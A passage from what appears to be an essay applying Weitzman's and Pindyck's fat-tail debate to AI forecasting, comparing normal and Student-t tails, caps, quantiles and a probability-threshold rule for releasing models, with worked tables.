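| 10°C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 20°C | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| Never | 13.0 | Infinite |

In the first row, the thin-tailed distribution justifies more spending on prevention because it puts more probability on moderate warming. The probability of warming above 2°C is 36% under the thin-tailed distribution and 23% under the Pareto.

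### Weitzman's answer

Weitzman had already replied to an earlier version of Nordhaus's critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (Weitzman, 2009). He accepted that nobody would pay everything to avoid a catastrophe, and that changing the utility function or cutting off the distribution removes the infinity. But the finite answer then depends on the choice of utility function or cutoff. In *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2011), he called infinity a "side show" that had distracted attention from this dependence.

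Pindyck's example supports both of them. It shows that a heavy tail doesn't always call for more precaution. But raising the limit from 10°C to 20°C increases the result by more than 60% with the Pareto distribution and by only 3% with the exponential, so anyone who uses the Pareto needs a good reason for their choice of limit.

Weitzman also argued that a policymaker who gives equal credence to a heavy-tailed and a thin-tailed analysis should lean towards the heavy-tailed one, because wrongly relying on the thin-tailed one would have much worse consequences. He compared the policymaker to a homeowner who hears from one adviser that fire insurance is unnecessary and from another that it is essential, and who would be unwise to choose between them by tossing a coin.

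### Bounds and caps

A bound works well when it is firm and close to the data. A language model that gives equal probability to each of 100,000 tokens has a loss of 11.5, and a developer could always use such a model instead. Capping the forecast at 11.5 makes the expected loss in the six-run example finite. Under a Student-t with ν = 4, the mean excess loss is then only about 0.2% above the median. Modelling the logarithm of the excess loss already keeps the forecast above the floor, if the floor is estimated correctly.

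A failure rate cannot exceed 1, but that bound is often too far above the likely rates to stop a heavy tail from raising the mean. The earlier prior for a failure rate was centred on 0.00001, with a scale of half a power of ten. If the prior is normal on a log scale, the mean rate is about 0.000019. If it is a Student-t with ν = 3, the mean is about 0.00047, or about 24 times as high, mostly because of rates above 0.1. Test results reduce this difference much more than the bound does. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the two means are about 0.000018 and 0.000027.

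Compute has no obvious ceiling of this kind, but a developer has a budget. Capping compute means counting every outcome above some limit as exactly that limit. This is the mean compute under different caps, with both the cap and the mean as multiples of the median.

| Cap | Normal | Student-t, ν = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| 1 million | 1.04 | 1.7 |
| 1 billion | 1.04 | About 100 |
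| None | 1.04 | Infinite |

Setting a cap of 1,000 means assuming that the developer would give up before using more than 10^26.5 operations. If so, the mean is meaningful and the choice of tail barely affects it. The developer should still add the loss from failing to reach the target.

Truncation goes further than a cap because it deletes the outcomes beyond the limit and rescales the probabilities of the rest. This is reasonable if those outcomes are impossible, but if they are just hard to imagine, the forecast leaves out the risk the analysis was supposed to measure.

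### Quantiles and a release threshold

Every distribution has quantiles, even if its mean is infinite or undefined. To have a 95% chance of reaching the target loss, the developer in the example needs about 1.5 times the median compute under the normal distribution and 1.8 times under the Student-t with ν = 4. For a 99.9% chance, the figures are 2.3 and 6.7. Deciding by quantile ignores how far a miss goes beyond the quantile, which is reasonable for a training budget but not for a disaster whose harm keeps growing as the miss gets larger.

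A rule based on the probability of crossing a threshold makes a similar assumption. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible system in which developers estimate their models' risks and regulators compare the estimates with preset limits. For example, such a rule might stop a release if there is more than a 1% chance that the forecast misses by over 3 scale units in the dangerous direction.

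| Distribution | Chance of a dangerous miss | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.13% | Release |
| Student-t, ν = 10 | 0.67% | Release |
| Student-t, ν = 3 | 2.9% | Stop |
| Cauchy (ν = 1) | 10% | Stop |

With the same forecast and scale, the decision depends on ν. It switches between ν = 6, where the chance of exceeding the threshold is 1.2%, and ν = 7, where it is just under 1%. Twenty past errors are too few to distinguish these two values. The decision also depends on the scale. If the true scale is more than 29% larger than the estimate, even a normal distribution gives a more than 1% chance of exceeding the original threshold.

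A developer who can't determine ν can average over its possible values. With equal weights on the normal and on ν = 3, the chance of a dangerous miss is 1.5%, so the rule stops the release, as Weitzman's argument would suggest. The rule allows the release only if the weight on ν = 3 is below about 32%. That threshold is probably more useful to a regulator than a single probability, because it shows that two sides who disagree about the release would have to disagree about whether the weight should be above or below 32%.

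Weitzman recommends reporting results for many assumptions about the extremes. *A tale of tails* (2011) does this for the social cost of carbon dioxide by running one model with thin, intermediate and fat tails. The equivalent for an AI forecast is to report the decision for several values of ν, along with the value of ν at which the decision changes.

### The case against heavy tails by default

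Very wide intervals can make a good forecast look useless. These are the intervals for the loss in the six-run example, with the widened standard error.

| Distribution | 80% interval | 99.9% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.970 to 1.999 | 1.949 to 2.024 |
| Student-t, ν = 4 | 1.967 to 2.002 | 1.901 to 2.100 |
| Cauchy (ν = 1) | 1.951 to 2.021 | 1.70 to 29 billion |

A developer choosing between two ordinary training plans needs the 80% interval, which is narrow in every row. Someone who saw only the Cauchy's 99.9% interval would think the forecast was worthless. The upper limit of that interval is also unrealistically high, since guessing at random gives a loss of only 11.5.

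The probabilities a forecaster gives to extreme outcomes depend largely on which family of distributions they choose. Pindyck makes this objection about climate change, where he knew of no data that could test one family against another. AI forecasters have the same difficulty, because their records are short and they can't identify the tail from average scores.

False alarms also do harm. The 1% rule makes sense if a dangerous miss does 100 times as much harm as stopping a release, and stopping the release prevents that harm. If the errors are actually normally distributed, stopping 1,000 such releases would prevent only about as much harm as stopping 135 releases causes. Pindyck points out that precautions compete for the same money. If each of 12 possible catastrophes seemed to justify spending 10% of national income, the total would be 120%. A developer who assumed a heavy tail for every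 possible failure could run into the same problem.

The main reply is that a normal distribution is an equally strong assumption. Weitzman fitted a normal and a Pareto to the same two facts about how much the climate warms when carbon dioxide doubles: a median of 3°C and a 15% chance of more than 4.5°C. The chance of warming above 10°C was 1.4% under the Pareto and less than one in a million under the normal. No data supported the smaller figure any better than the larger one. A low probability is also no reason to ignore a risk. *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter* (Quiggin, 2018) notes that most risks people insure against, such as car crashes, have less than a 5% chance of happening.

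False alarms can also be worth accepting. If the errors follow a Student-t distribution with ν = 3, releasing those 1,000 models would lead to about 29 dangerous misses. Those misses would do as much harm as 2,900 stopped releases, nearly three times the harm of stopping all 1,000 models.

The critics of heavy tails are right about decisions that depend on the middle of the forecast, such as choosing a training plan or setting an ordinary budget. They are also right when a firm bound limits the damage or a long, relevant record supports a lighter tail. A heavy tail is the better choice when the harm would come from a larger forecast error than any in the past, would far outweigh the burden of precaution, and would be hard to reverse.

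Reversibility matters because it lets people wait and learn. Weitzman accepts that waiting would be sensible if greenhouse gases left the air quickly, but much of the carbon dioxide stays there for centuries. A developer who keeps a model on its own servers can withdraw it soon after the first serious failure. That developer can therefore act on a less cautious forecast than one who publishes the model's weights and cannot recall them.
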